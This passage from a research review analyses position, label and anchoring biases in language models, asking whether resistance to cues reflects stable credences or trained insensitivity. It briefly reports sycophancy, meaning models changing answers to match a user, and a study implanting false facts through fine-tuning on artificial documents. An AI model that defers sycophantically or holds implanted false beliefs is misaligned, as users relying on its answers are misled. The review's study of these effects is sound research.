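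Ku's repeated runs also suggest that much of the change was random. Over five runs of the same questions, the 7-billion-parameter model gave the same answer every time on only 35% of them, and the 8-billion one on 45%. When five answers are not all the same, at least four of the ten pairs disagree. Two runs without shuffling would therefore differ on at least 26% of the questions for the 7-billion model and 22% for the 8-billion one, although some of those differences would be between two wrong answers.

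Ku's figures also show that the apparent gain in stability depends heavily on accuracy. Shuffling changed whether GPT-5 was right on 5 questions, compared with 308 for the 7-billion-parameter model. But GPT-5 missed only about 15 questions in at least one order, while the smaller model missed about 600. Among the questions each model missed at least once, the share that changed was 51% for both small models and ranged from 33% (GPT-5) to 70% across the six larger ones. The counts for the best models are very small, but they suggest that these models are steadier mainly because fewer questions are difficult for them.

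### First letters and written answers

One common measurement error makes tuned models look *more* biased. Letter probabilities can mislead when a tuned model begins its answer with other words before naming its choice. In *Look at the Text* (2024), Wang, Hu and colleagues compared the most probable first letter with the answers four tuned models wrote when asked for a single letter. They trained a classifier to identify the choice in the written text.

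The table shows how often the two answers differed, the models' MMLU accuracy under each method, and how much their answers varied when the order of the options changed. The last measure is entropy, which is 0 if the answer never changes and 1 if the answers split evenly between two options.

| Model | First letter and text differ | Accuracy, first letter / text | Entropy, first letter / text |
|---|---|---|---|
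| Mistral 7B | 10.2% | 53.2% / 53.6% | 0.52 / 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% / 47.6% | 0.96 / 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% / 43.1% | 1.04 / 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% / 50.8% | 0.87 / 0.56 |

For three of the models, the written answers were more accurate and changed less than the answers taken from first-letter probabilities. Gemma often started its reply with "Answer:", so its first-letter probabilities described a reply it was unlikely to give. Reading a later token helped somewhat, but the written answers were still more stable. Mistral nearly always began with a letter, and the two methods gave almost the same results for it.

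Comparing both versions by first letters can therefore hide a benefit of tuning. The error may also have contributed to the higher BiasScores that Reif and Schwartz found in tuned models, since they too read label probabilities. But their prompts included solved examples, which showed the models which format to use. A well-designed prompt can largely avoid the problem. Fei and colleagues used an instruction that left only 0.56% of the probability outside the option letters across all the models they tested.

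### Evidence that part of the reduction is real

Bhatt and Ivanova's data help check whether tuning weakens a label preference or just adds knowledge. They estimated each label's average log-probability on 100 questions, half with the correct answer "yes" and half "no", then subtracted that average from the label's log-probability on the remaining questions. This removes a constant preference for "yes" or "no" but preserves the model's ability to distinguish questions whose answer is "yes" from those whose answer is "no". The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on four yes/no datasets.

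| Dataset | Base, before → after correction | Tuned, before → after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 74.2% → 86.6% | 78.8% → 84.6% |
| Reading comprehension (bAbI) | 59.0% → 87.9% | 86.6% → 88.7% |
| Properties of objects (COMPS) | 79.0% → 87.0% | 86.3% → 86.3% |
| Everyday knowledge (EWoK) | 65.9% → 72.5% | 75.0% → 75.5% |

Before correction, the tuned model is ahead by 4.6 to 27.6 points. After correction, the two versions are within about 3 points of each other, and the base model is slightly ahead on two datasets. The two versions could therefore distinguish "yes" from "no" questions about equally well, and most of the tuned model's advantage came from a weaker label preference relative to that ability. Sharpening cannot explain the original gap, because it never changes which label is most probable. Greater knowledge is not a good explanation either, since the corrected scores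 are so similar.

This is good evidence of a real reduction, but it covers one pair of models and one kind of label. The prompts also included two solved examples, so tuning may have weakened a preference that the examples induced. On the MMLU questions, where the models chose among four letters, the correction made little difference to the accuracy of either version.

The equivalence tests support the narrower claim that shuffling rarely changes whether the three best models answer correctly. It did so on at most 11 of 1,037 questions. This stability benefits anyone who relies on the answers, even if it comes entirely from larger margins. But the law test is easy for these models, so the result cannot show that they would remain stable on harder questions.

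Fei and colleagues fitted a statistical model that gives each language model its own set of position preferences, which gain weight as a question becomes harder relative to that model's ability. If this describes language models correctly, the cue shift varies between questions, and a strong model could show little position bias on an easy test and much more on a hard one.

*Tampered ML* (2026) tests current models on a harder task, choosing between an original machine-learning research proposal and a version with a planted flaw. Models often chose the original when the two were shown in one order but not the other, and they usually favored one position consistently. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the most visible position effects. Yet in 92.0% of the cases where it was right in only one order, its explanation for the right choice identified the planted flaw. In those cases, the order affected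 whether it found a flaw that it was able to find.

Even when models chose correctly both times, they reasoned for longer and then reported lower confidence when the original came second. Accuracy and flip rates would not show this effect of position, because the answers were the same.

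## Two explanations of resistance: stable credences and trained insensitivity

Some models keep their answers when a cue appears, even on questions hard enough to reveal a bias. One explanation is that they have stable credences, meaning their information supports the answer so firmly that the cue makes little difference. Another is trained insensitivity, meaning they learned in training to give that kind of cue little weight, regardless of their credence in the answer. A low flip rate is consistent with both explanations, but they imply different behavior on new questions and new cues.

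### Stable credences

Two people can be equally confident and still differ in how easily new information changes their minds. Suppose one has seen a coin land heads once in two tosses and the other has seen twenty heads in forty. If neither began with any view about the coin, both give heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss. After one more head, the first person's probability rises to 0.60 and the second's only to 0.51.

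Skyrms (1977), in *Resiliency, propensities, and causal necessity*, gave the name resiliency to this resistance to change. To measure it, take a set of further propositions, condition the probability on each combination of them that leaves the question open, and find the largest change:

resilience = 1 − max | P(answer, given the combination) − P(answer) |

The result depends on which propositions are in the set. A credence about Gandhi's age could be resilient to slot machine results and still change completely after an encyclopedia entry. In *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005), the philosopher James Joyce connects resilience to the *weight* of evidence, which is how much relevant evidence there is. He distinguishes this from the *balance* of evidence, which is how strongly it favours one side. The two coin watchers' evidence has the same balance, but the second watcher's evidence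 has more weight.

A large model may have been trained on Gandhi's dates of birth and death, obituaries giving his age, and accounts of his last year, all of which support the answer 78. If that makes its credence resilient, an irrelevant 64 in the prompt is unlikely to change it. This would explain why larger base models can be more robust without any post-training, and why reasoning helps on questions with facts to recall. It also fits Ok and colleagues' finding that flips occur mostly where the two most probable options are close in probability.

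### Standards for attributing beliefs

The stable-credence explanation assumes that models have credences. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for deciding whether a representation inside a model plays the role of a belief. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

- *Accuracy*: it is mostly right on questions whose answers the model should have learned.
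- *Coherence*: it roughly obeys logic and probability theory, and it treats sentences with the same meaning alike, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup".
- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading it works across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
- *Use*: the model relies on it to produce text. Researchers can test this by altering the representation and checking whether the answers get worse.

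Cue experiments test coherence more directly than any other standard, since new letters do not change a question's meaning. The chat models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested did not meet this standard, because their confidence in four rival answers added up to well over 100%.

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in language models, so they recommend also examining internal activations. But a representation can look like a belief merely because the test is narrow. In earlier work, they studied probes, small models trained to read truth or falsity from a language model's activations. The probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to 40–60% once the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had detected some property that matched truth only on the original sentences.

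The best behavioural evidence for credences comes from Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked for three probability judgments and thirteen decisions. Some decisions were the same choice in different words. For example, a bet that wins 2 points or loses 1 is worth taking if the probability of winning is above one third, and a test is worth doing above the same probability of disease if missing a disease is twice as bad as a false alarm.

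Smolin and Wilder then inferred a single degree of belief from some of a model's responses to a case and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of responses correctly about 80–95% of the time, and they stayed accurate for a wording or subject not used to fit the statistical model. Weaker models were less predictable, and many acted only at a higher degree of belief when the choice was worded as a bet. This effect was largely absent in the strongest models.

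These results make it reasonable to attribute credences to the strongest models, but they do not show that those credences resist cues. All sixteen prompts for a case share the same description of the patient, game or experiment. An irrelevant number in that description could therefore shift the inferred belief and all sixteen responses together, and the model would look just as coherent.

Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's credence can depend on the reasoning it happens to write. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek-V3.2 reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities for a case. A model could therefore resist a cue in one run and follow it in another.

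### Trained insensitivity

Under the alternative explanation, trained insensitivity, a model can resist bias without knowing the subject. If a model trains on thousands of questions whose right answers are spread evenly over the letters, any preference for A makes its predictions worse on average. Training therefore reduces that preference, both on questions the model can answer and on those where it can only guess. Developers can also train for insensitivity directly with consistency training, which trains a model to answer the same way with and without a cue. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) found in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* that this training reduced the influence of cues naming the right answer about as much as that of misleading ones.

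Two earlier results favour trained insensitivity. Post-training often weakens label bias but usually strengthens deference to the user, whereas both biases should shrink if post-training mainly made credences more stable. In Bhatt and Ivanova's test, tuning made Llama 3.1 8B's answers depend less on the labels "yes" and "no" without teaching the model much more about the questions.

Trained insensitivity does not require post-training. Base models are trained on text that contains many exams and quizzes, from which they could learn that letters are uninformative. A smaller bias in a larger base model is therefore compatible with either explanation.

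### Three models facing one cue

Three hypothetical models favour the right answer over a rival, and a cue favours the rival. Model A has a margin of 0.5 and a cue shift of −0.8. Model B has the same cue shift but a margin of 3.0. Model C has the same margin as Model A but a cue shift of only −0.1. The probabilities count only the two answers.

| Model | Margin | Cue shift | Log-odds with the cue | Probability of the right answer | Flip |
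|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 | 0.62 → 0.43 | Yes |
| B | 3.0 | −0.8 | 2.2 | 0.95 → 0.90 | No |
| C | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.62 → 0.60 | No |

B and C both pass a flip test. B is as sensitive to the cue as A, but its information outweighs the cue. C is no better informed than A but has learned to give the cue little weight.

In one variation, the questions are harder, so B's margin falls to 0.5 and the margins of A and C fall to 0.2. In another, the original questions come with an unfamiliar cue. This cue shifts A and B by −0.8, as before, but C's shift returns to −0.8 because C has never learned to ignore it. The table shows the log-odds with the cue.

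| Model | Harder question, familiar cue | Original question, unfamiliar cue |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.6 (flip) | −0.3 (flip) |
| B | −0.3 (flip) | 2.2 (no flip) |
| C | 0.1 (no flip) | −0.3 (flip) |

B fails on the hard question and C on the unfamiliar cue. No one could have predicted either failure from the first test alone. B's weakness matters more to a developer who uses a model for difficult medical questions, while C's matters more to one whose users write prompts in unexpected formats. A real model can have both large margins on some subjects and learned insensitivity to some cues.

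### Why a large margin is not yet a stable credence

B's margin of 3.0 shows that B strongly favours its answer, but not why. Some evidence suggests that such scores reflect a graded sense of confidence. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and Ovsjanikov (2026) tested four models on three visual discrimination tasks and one memory-based task. The answer scores behaved as if they tracked an underlying decision variable, as confidence does in theories of human and animal decisions. When the models could decline to answer, they withheld low-confidence answers, and accuracy on the rest rose almost to its maximum.

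Even so, sharpening could raise A's margin to B's level without adding any information, and A would still flip.

A margin also leaves out the weight of the evidence. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured weight in nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They described a coin's past tosses to a model, either as a full record of heads and tails or as a summary such as "48 heads and 16 tails". They then added new tosses and asked for an estimate. The weight of the old evidence, in tosses, is

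weight = number of new tosses × (influence of the old proportion of heads ÷ influence of the new proportion)

If an estimate depends twice as much on the old proportion as on the proportion in sixteen new tosses, the old evidence has a weight of 32 tosses. An ideal reasoner would give a weight of 64 to both a record of 64 tosses and a summary of it. The models gave the records weights of 20 to 53 and the summaries weights of 9 to 151. The largest model came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

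A more direct comparison used only records and summaries that led to nearly the same initial estimate. After the same sixteen new tosses, the two estimates moved by clearly different amounts in five of the six models that Li, Wu and colleagues ran on their own computers. In four of these models, the estimate from the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one from the record, and in the fifth, the estimate from the record moved 2.5 times as far. Nobody could have predicted these differences from the initial estimates. But when three of the models first wrote out the counts in their reasoning, they gave both the record and the summary a weight of 58 to 67.

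Li, Wu and colleagues suggest that models re-estimate how much evidence supports a belief from the text in their context, rather than storing that information. If the same holds for facts learned in training, size alone would do little to make credences resilient. The experiment doesn't test this, because it supplied all the evidence in the prompt, whereas a model learns Gandhi's age from its training text.

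Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, studied facts that models bring with them. They score a belief by how many other claims it survives. If a model accepts that Oslo is in Norway but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden, its belief is less stable than its belief that Paris is in France, even if it gives both the same probability. The measure is

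stability = share of the claims the model does not reject that leave the belief above the model's threshold for belief

Dies and colleagues used probes to estimate these probabilities from the activations of twelve instruction-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The study covered city locations, medical treatments and word definitions. A belief's probability explained less than half of the variation in its stability, with medians of 39–47% across the three subjects. Stability was not consistently related to the number of parameters. It was usually higher in tuned models than in their base versions.

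They also compared pairs of beliefs with similar probabilities, then challenged the model about each belief three times. On average, the less stable belief moved more in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but most of these differences were small and only 11 were clearly above zero. Stability seems to help predict how a model will react beyond what probability alone predicts, but the evidence that it affects behaviour is still modest.

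Stable credences can also be inaccurate. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), models had to match three pieces of writing to their writers' ages. Three of six recent models averaged between 0.69 and 1.05 correct matches, when random guessing would average 1, yet their average confidence was 73–88%. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time, but its average confidence was 67%.

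False beliefs can also be hard to dislodge. *Believe It or Not* (2025) compared ways of implanting false facts in a model. Models dropped facts implanted through prompts or direct edits when challenged, but kept most of those implanted by fine-tuning on artificial documents. Telling the fine-tuned model that its training had included false information weakened its belief only slightly. One model learned that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. It applied the false law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. A test with only one kind of prompt could therefore have overstated or understated how firmly the model held the belief.

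### Learning which cues are informative

A third possibility is that a model learns to distinguish informative cues from noise. It would then ignore slot machines but still listen to a user who knows the subject. Probability theory gives the right response to any cue. For a model that favours C over B, it is

log-odds with the cue = margin + log [P(cue if C is right) ÷ P(cue if B is right)]

A slot machine is equally likely to stop on 64 whatever Gandhi's age was, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. An ideal reasoner would therefore ignore the number even when undecided. A user's statement "I think the answer is B" can be evidence. If users write this 60% of the time when B is right and 20% of the time when C is right, the log of the ratio is log (0.2 ÷ 0.6), or about −1.1, and a model that favors C by a margin of 0.5 should switch to B. If users are only guessing, they are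 equally likely to write it in either case, and the model should stay with C.

Model C in the example above would keep its answer both times if it had learned to discount opinions in general. It would look robust in an experiment where every suggested answer is wrong, but in ordinary use it would ignore good advice. Learning to discount opinions selectively is harder because the same words deserve different weight depending on who says them.

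A test for selectivity must vary the evidence itself as well as its surroundings. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) offers two ways to do this. One places a single strong piece of evidence at four different points among ten items, where its position should not matter. The other presents a supporting item, an equally strong opposing item, and then both together. If the model weighs evidence consistently, the effect of the pair should equal the sum of the two separate effects. A model that had learned to ignore additions to the prompt could pass both tests by leaving its credence unchanged, so researchers also need to check that each item has an effect of about the right size on its own.

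### Does the distinction collapse?

A sceptic could object that stability of belief is just a sufficiently general insensitivity. If training made a model insensitive to letters, positions, stray numbers and every other irrelevant feature on every question, its answers would stay the same whenever they should, and it is unclear what a stable belief would add.

Interpretationism, a view in philosophy of mind, supports this objection. As Smolin and Wilder describe it, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. How the system came to behave that way would then be irrelevant to whether its beliefs are stable.

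The main reply is that the cause matters for untested prompts. B and C behave alike on the first test but differently on the next two, and any test can include only some of the possible questions and cues. An interpretationist also has reason to care about the cause, because attributing a belief to a model is useful only if it predicts new behaviour. That is why Smolin and Wilder tested the beliefs they inferred on wordings and subjects they had not used to infer them.

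A model can also be insensitive to information that should change its answer. Li, Wu and colleagues told models to assume a certain probability of heads, in the firmest version "regardless of any observations". When they then asked how many of the next hundred tosses would be heads, none of the models they could measure revised the answer in response to new tosses. The answers were stable only because the models were following an instruction, and no evidence supported them. Insensitivity amounts to stable belief only if the model still responds to relevant information, which requires it to distinguish relevant information from irrelevant information.

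The objection is therefore right about an ideal case that no current model is known to reach. In practice, resistance probably has a mix of causes. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) hypothesizes that a language model's beliefs, where it has any, come from internal heuristics that sometimes conflict. If so, the same model could resist a cue about Gandhi's age because it has a stable credence about the answer, resist another on an obscure question because training made it insensitive to such cues, and be swayed by a third.

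### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations also predict different changes inside a model. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens to information that a model has learned but is not rewarded for using in post-training. The information is *erased* if it can no longer be recovered from the activations, *rerouted* if it can still be recovered but affects the decision less, and *rescaled* if it still affects the decision but accounts for less of the variation in the activations.

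In small models trained on artificial sequences, unrewarded information was erased only under prolonged pressure to shrink the model's weights. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning, one kind of unrewarded information was 98% as recoverable as before, but its effect on decisions had fallen to 15% of the original. Trained insensitivity to a cue could work the same way. If so, finding a cue in a model's activations would not show that it still affects the model's answer. To test that, researchers would have to change the cue's representation and see whether the answer changes.

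| Test | Stable credences | Trained insensitivity | Learned selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior confidence | Resistance is strong where the answer has firm support and weak where the model is unsure | Cue shifts are small even where the model is guessing | Noise has little effect at any confidence, and good evidence can change close answers |
| Novelty of the cue | Resistance carries over to new cues of similar strength | Resistance fades as cues differ more from those in training | Resistance carries over if the model recognizes the new cue as noise |
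| Relevance of the cue | Strong new evidence can still change the answer | Helpful cues lose influence along with misleading ones of the same form | Helpful cues keep their influence |
| Internal change | Support for the answer grows, and the cue's effect may remain | The cue is still recoverable but affects the answer less | The cue's effect depends on whether the model represents it as informative |

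## Whether resistance follows the model's prior confidence

The stable-credence explanation predicts that a model will resist cues best where it was already confident, while trained insensitivity predicts that cues will have little effect even where it was guessing. Telling these apart requires measuring the model's confidence on each question before the cue appears. Owusu and Feldman provide the most direct test for anchoring.

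### Certainty and anchoring in six models

They tested three versions each of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model: base, instruction-tuned and a distilled version that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger R1 model. The 50 questions came from a collection of anchoring experiments on people. Each question appeared once on its own, once after a slot machine had stopped on a low number and once after it had stopped on a high one, always with the same nine candidate answers.

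Owusu and Feldman define a model's certainty as the highest probability it gives to any candidate when there is no anchor. Certainty therefore ranges from 0.11, when all nine candidates are equally likely, to 1. They measure the anchor's effect by total variation distance, the amount of probability that moves between candidates. Two anchors, 50 questions and six models gave 600 observations. The table shows how much the distance changes when certainty is one standard deviation higher.

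| Regression | Change in distance |
|---|---|
| All six models together | −0.037 |
| All six, with a baseline for each model and question | −0.052 |
| Base models | −0.012 (not significant) |
| Instruction-tuned models | −0.084 |
| Distilled models | −0.066 |

The slope for instruction-tuned models is steeper than the slope for base models by 0.072, and the slope for distilled models by 0.054. Both differences are statistically significant. Accuracy made no significant difference once the regression included certainty (p = 0.48). The main results also held when Owusu and Feldman extended the test to 99 questions.

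Models that were confidently wrong resisted the anchor about as well as models that were confidently right. This fits an explanation based on large margins better than one based on knowledge, because a margin measures how strongly a model favours its answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

The accuracy result is less decisive than it looks, however, because the measure captures knowledge only loosely. Owusu and Feldman average the candidates, weighted by their probabilities, and take the distance from the truth. A model with no information about Gandhi's age that gave all nine candidates equal probability would average 73, five years below the right answer of 78. A model that put all its probability on 72 would be six years off, and so would score as slightly less accurate.

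The weak slope for base models may arise because the two models' confidence scales differ. Suppose each model answers two questions, with these results:

| Model | Certainty | Probability moved |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| First | 0.4 | 0.06 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.08 |

Within each model, higher certainty goes with less movement. But the best-fitting line through all four points is flat, because the second model is both more certain and more easily moved.

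Owusu and Feldman's separate regressions for each model support this explanation. The slopes are −0.055 for base Llama and −0.023 for base Qwen, though the Qwen slope is only marginally significant. Instruction tuning may have strengthened the relationship only in Qwen, since the slope is much steeper in tuned Qwen (−0.084) but almost unchanged in tuned Llama (−0.053).

These per-model slopes are doubtful, though, because the regressions give each question its own baseline and a model has only one certainty value per question, the same for both anchors. The baselines could then absorb the whole effect of certainty, so the regression as described cannot separate that effect from the baselines. The gap between base and tuned models also remained when each model had its own baseline, which should remove most of a simple difference in level. Different confidence scales are therefore a plausible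 but probably incomplete explanation for the weak base slope.

High anchors moved more probability than low anchors in all six models. The difference ranged from 0.023 to 0.128 and was significant in four models. The asymmetry was largest at medium certainty. In instruction-tuned Qwen it persisted when certainty was above 0.8, although it varied widely between questions. Certainty cannot explain the asymmetry, because certainty is the same for both anchors on a given question.

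Owusu and Feldman suggest that models are more sensitive to numbers that extend the range of answers upward. The choice of anchors could also matter. In the Gandhi question, the high anchor of 79 is one year from the right answer and the low anchor of 64 is fourteen years away. A model that favours 78 probably assigns a higher probability to 79 than to 64, so 78 leads 79 by a smaller margin than it leads 64, a difference that the top probability alone does not capture.

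### What a constant cue shift would produce

Another problem with total variation distance is that the same cue shift moves less probability when a model is nearly certain, as the earlier examples of margins showed. The next table illustrates this with an anchor that is assumed to add 0.5 to the log-odds of the answer it names, however confident the model is. The first row has nine equally likely candidates, and the others have only the favourite and the anchored answer.

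| Certainty | Anchored answer, before → after | Probability moved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.11 → 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 → 0.52 | 0.12 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 → 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 → 0.016 | 0.006 |

A cue of constant strength would have its largest effect at medium certainty and almost none near 1. As certainty rises from 0.60 to 0.90, the shift in probability shrinks by about 0.07, similar in size to the slopes that Owusu and Feldman report. Their results therefore don't show that confident models give an anchor less weight. The anchor may have the same weight at every level of certainty but shift the probability less when the margin is large.

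Log-odds avoid this problem. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) report them for the base and instruction-tuned versions in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*. They turned 100 questions into multiple-choice items with nine lettered options and compared each anchor with a control sentence with a string of Xs in place of the number. The cue shift here is the change in the log-odds of the right answer against the anchored one.

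| Model | Cue shift, low / high anchor | Total variation distance, low / high anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | −0.12 / −0.31 | 0.06 / 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | −0.78 / −1.41 | 0.15 / 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | −1.28 / −2.29 | 0.20 / 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tuned | −3.69 / −7.10 | 0.37 / 0.44 |

Cue shifts in the tuned versions are about three times as large as in the base versions for Qwen, and about five to six times as large for Llama. Sharpening could account for part of this increase. But if post-training had made these models less sensitive to stray numbers, their cue shifts should have shrunk. The total variation distances also rose, so the tuned models' answers were no more resistant to the cues on average.

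Owusu and colleagues use these shifts mainly to trace anchoring through the models' internal computation. They do not compare the shift on each question with the margin before the anchor, so their analysis cannot show whether confidence weakens the cue itself.

### Other measures of confidence

Studies of other cues also find a link with confidence, using rougher measures. Temkit found that earlier verdicts in a conversation had the most effect on items where the model was uncertain, as measured by how much its verdict varied over ten fresh runs. The effect was 0.36 standard deviations on the most uncertain items and still 0.15 on items where all ten runs agreed. But ten identical verdicts are only a crude sign of certainty, since a model that answers "yes" 95% of the time will produce ten in a row more than half the time.

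Across all items, uncertainty also correlated with the size of the change in verdicts (0.47). Some of this correlation is due to chance. If a model answers "yes" half the time, its share of "yes" verdicts will differ by about 18 percentage points on average between two sets of ten runs with the same prompt, while a model that always gives the same verdict will show no difference.

A model's stated confidence is a less reliable guide to whether it will resist. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) tested models on prompts containing a distractor that conflicted with what they knew. On questions where the models' knowledge was less certain, lower stated confidence predicted that a model would follow the distractor. But when the instructions emphasized Claude's own knowledge, it often followed distractors while stating high confidence. The paper concludes that stated confidence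 varied with the framing of the instructions, not with what the model knew.

Differences in confidence could also explain why some models seem less sycophantic than others. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, compared how often models changed their answers to match a user or a source described as trustworthy. Claude Opus 5 changed its answer 21% of the time for the user and 27% for the trustworthy source, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time for the user and 98% for the trustworthy source. Shapira and colleagues note that a model that assigns its own answer a higher probability could be harder to move, whoever disagrees with it. If so, Opus 5 could have a low rate without being especially resistant to users.

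### Anchors when the model knows nothing

Researchers have long expected knowledge to affect anchoring. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, a 2023 study of GPT-3, argues that a model that knows the answer will simply give it. Because GPT-3 knew the answers to many standard questions, such as the number of countries in Africa, the study used estimates of the length of a character sequence instead.

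Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, compared familiar facts with invented quantities in gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The study uses the anchoring index, which for each question is

index = (estimate after high anchor − estimate after low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchor makes no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates move as far apart as the anchors. People averaged about 0.49 in the study Bose uses for comparison.

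The model's median index was exactly 0 on familiar facts and between 0.90 and 1.01 on invented quantities, where it roughly repeated the anchor. Telling the model that it was in a study of anchoring bias did not reduce the effect. Giving it a sceptical personality reduced the index only slightly, from 1.01 to 0.98 when the prompt mentioned the study and from 0.95 to 0.90 when it did not. Bose also found that in 3–4% of answers about invented quantities, the model rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude higher, so it sometimes judged whether a number was reasonable even without specific knowledge.

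The contrast is large, but it comes from one model, and a median of 0 doesn't rule out an effect on a minority of the familiar questions. The index also uses only the numbers the model writes, so it can't detect an anchor that shifts the model's probabilities on a familiar question without changing its answer, as happened in Owusu and Feldman's smaller models. Bose also didn't include partly familiar questions, on which people still anchor substantially.

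It is also unclear whether the model's behaviour on the invented quantities is a bias. If someone asks whether a kilogram of an invented mineral costs more or less than 40 crowns, a guess near 40 is reasonable for anyone with no other information, because people tend to ask about plausible numbers. Bose similarly suggests that using the only available signal may be rational.

This defence does not apply to a number from a slot machine. Ignorance makes it reasonable to give weak evidence more influence on the answer, but an irrelevant number is still not evidence.

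*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) separates these cases by presenting the same number either as the output of an unrelated random-number generator or as a figure from a reliable source. The difference between the anchoring indices for the two versions shows whether a model takes the source into account. Jhang uses 50 factual questions and points out that a model that knows the exact answer may reasonably ignore both numbers. The comparison would therefore be most informative with quantities the model doesn't know, such as Bose's.

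A lack of information can also make a model's answers vary randomly instead of shifting toward the anchor. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, a 2024 study of GPT models, found no consistent anchoring effect on questions where the background hint in the prompt was irrelevant. Random variation in the answers seemed to mask any effect.

### Position bias on uncertain questions

*Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering* (Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino, 2025) tested position bias while varying how much information the models had for choosing an answer. It used 7,609 questions in Italian, each with two answer options shown in both orders. The easiest version included a passage containing the right answer. The second left out the passage. The third replaced both options with irrelevant answers, so neither was right.

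They also used two sets of human judgments in which one option was better than the other. One compares answers to open-ended questions, and the other compares the persuasiveness of replies in online debates. The table shows accuracy when the right or better answer came first, minus accuracy when it came second, in percentage points. A positive number means the model favoured the first option. Where neither answer is right, the table compares how often the model chose each position.

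| Model | With passage | Without passage | Neither right | Better answer | More persuasive reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 37.4 | 54.0 | 46.5 | −34.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.1 | 3.3 | −17.9 | 17.3 | −52.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 2.1 | 15.3 | 35.4 | 30.1 | −48.7 |
| Gemini 2 | 1.7 | −6.9 | −26.6 | −4.7 | −29.6 |
| Phi-4 14B | 1.1 | −12.4 | 41.7 | 28.3 | −64.2 |

In all five models, the difference between positions was larger without the passage, and larger still when neither answer was right. With the passage, high accuracy limits how large the difference can be, but at around 92% accuracy the limit is about 16 points, and four of the models were within about 2 points of zero. Unusable replies inflate some of the other figures. Without the passage, more than a quarter of Llama's replies were unusable when the wrong answer came first. Leaving out such replies would reduce its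 difference from 37 points to about 32.

Labruna and colleagues describe the growth as exponential, but three difficulty levels without a numerical scale can't establish that. They also did not measure how confident each model was. Without the passage, the other four models had average accuracies of 68–73%, yet their differences ranged from 3 to 15 points. If accuracy is a fair guide to uncertainty here, models that were about equally uncertain still varied widely in position bias.

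The direction of the bias also changed. Phi-4 favoured the second option when the passage was missing and the first when neither answer was right. All five models favoured the second reply when judging persuasiveness. Labruna and colleagues suggest that models may have learned from online debates that stronger arguments often come later, in response to weaker ones. Position can therefore affect the answer more when the model is uncertain, but the task seems to influence which position the model prefers, so a constant cue shift cannot describe this pattern.

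In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) compared questions that have right answers with questions about political views and values. They tested instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. For each question, they calculated the share of prompt variants that produced the model's most common answer, so a score of 1 means the answer never changed.

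| Change to the prompt | Objective questions | Belief-style questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Format | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| All seven kinds of change | 0.849 | 0.787 |

Reordering the options produced by far the lowest consistency and the largest gap between the two kinds of question. But the score for objective questions, 0.485, is suspiciously low. Average consistency cannot be lower than average accuracy, because the most common answer must appear at least as often as the right one. The score would therefore mean that the models answered fewer than half of the objective questions correctly. Those questions include ARC, and the tuned Mistral 7B answered 88% of ARC's easy questions correctly in Mina and colleagues' test.

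One possible explanation is that the score compares letters instead of the answers beside them. Kamal and colleagues say they mapped substituted labels back to the original options, but it is less clear whether they did the same for reordered options. If they did not, a model that chose the same answer after it moved from A to C would count as inconsistent. The scores for option order are therefore weak evidence about position bias.

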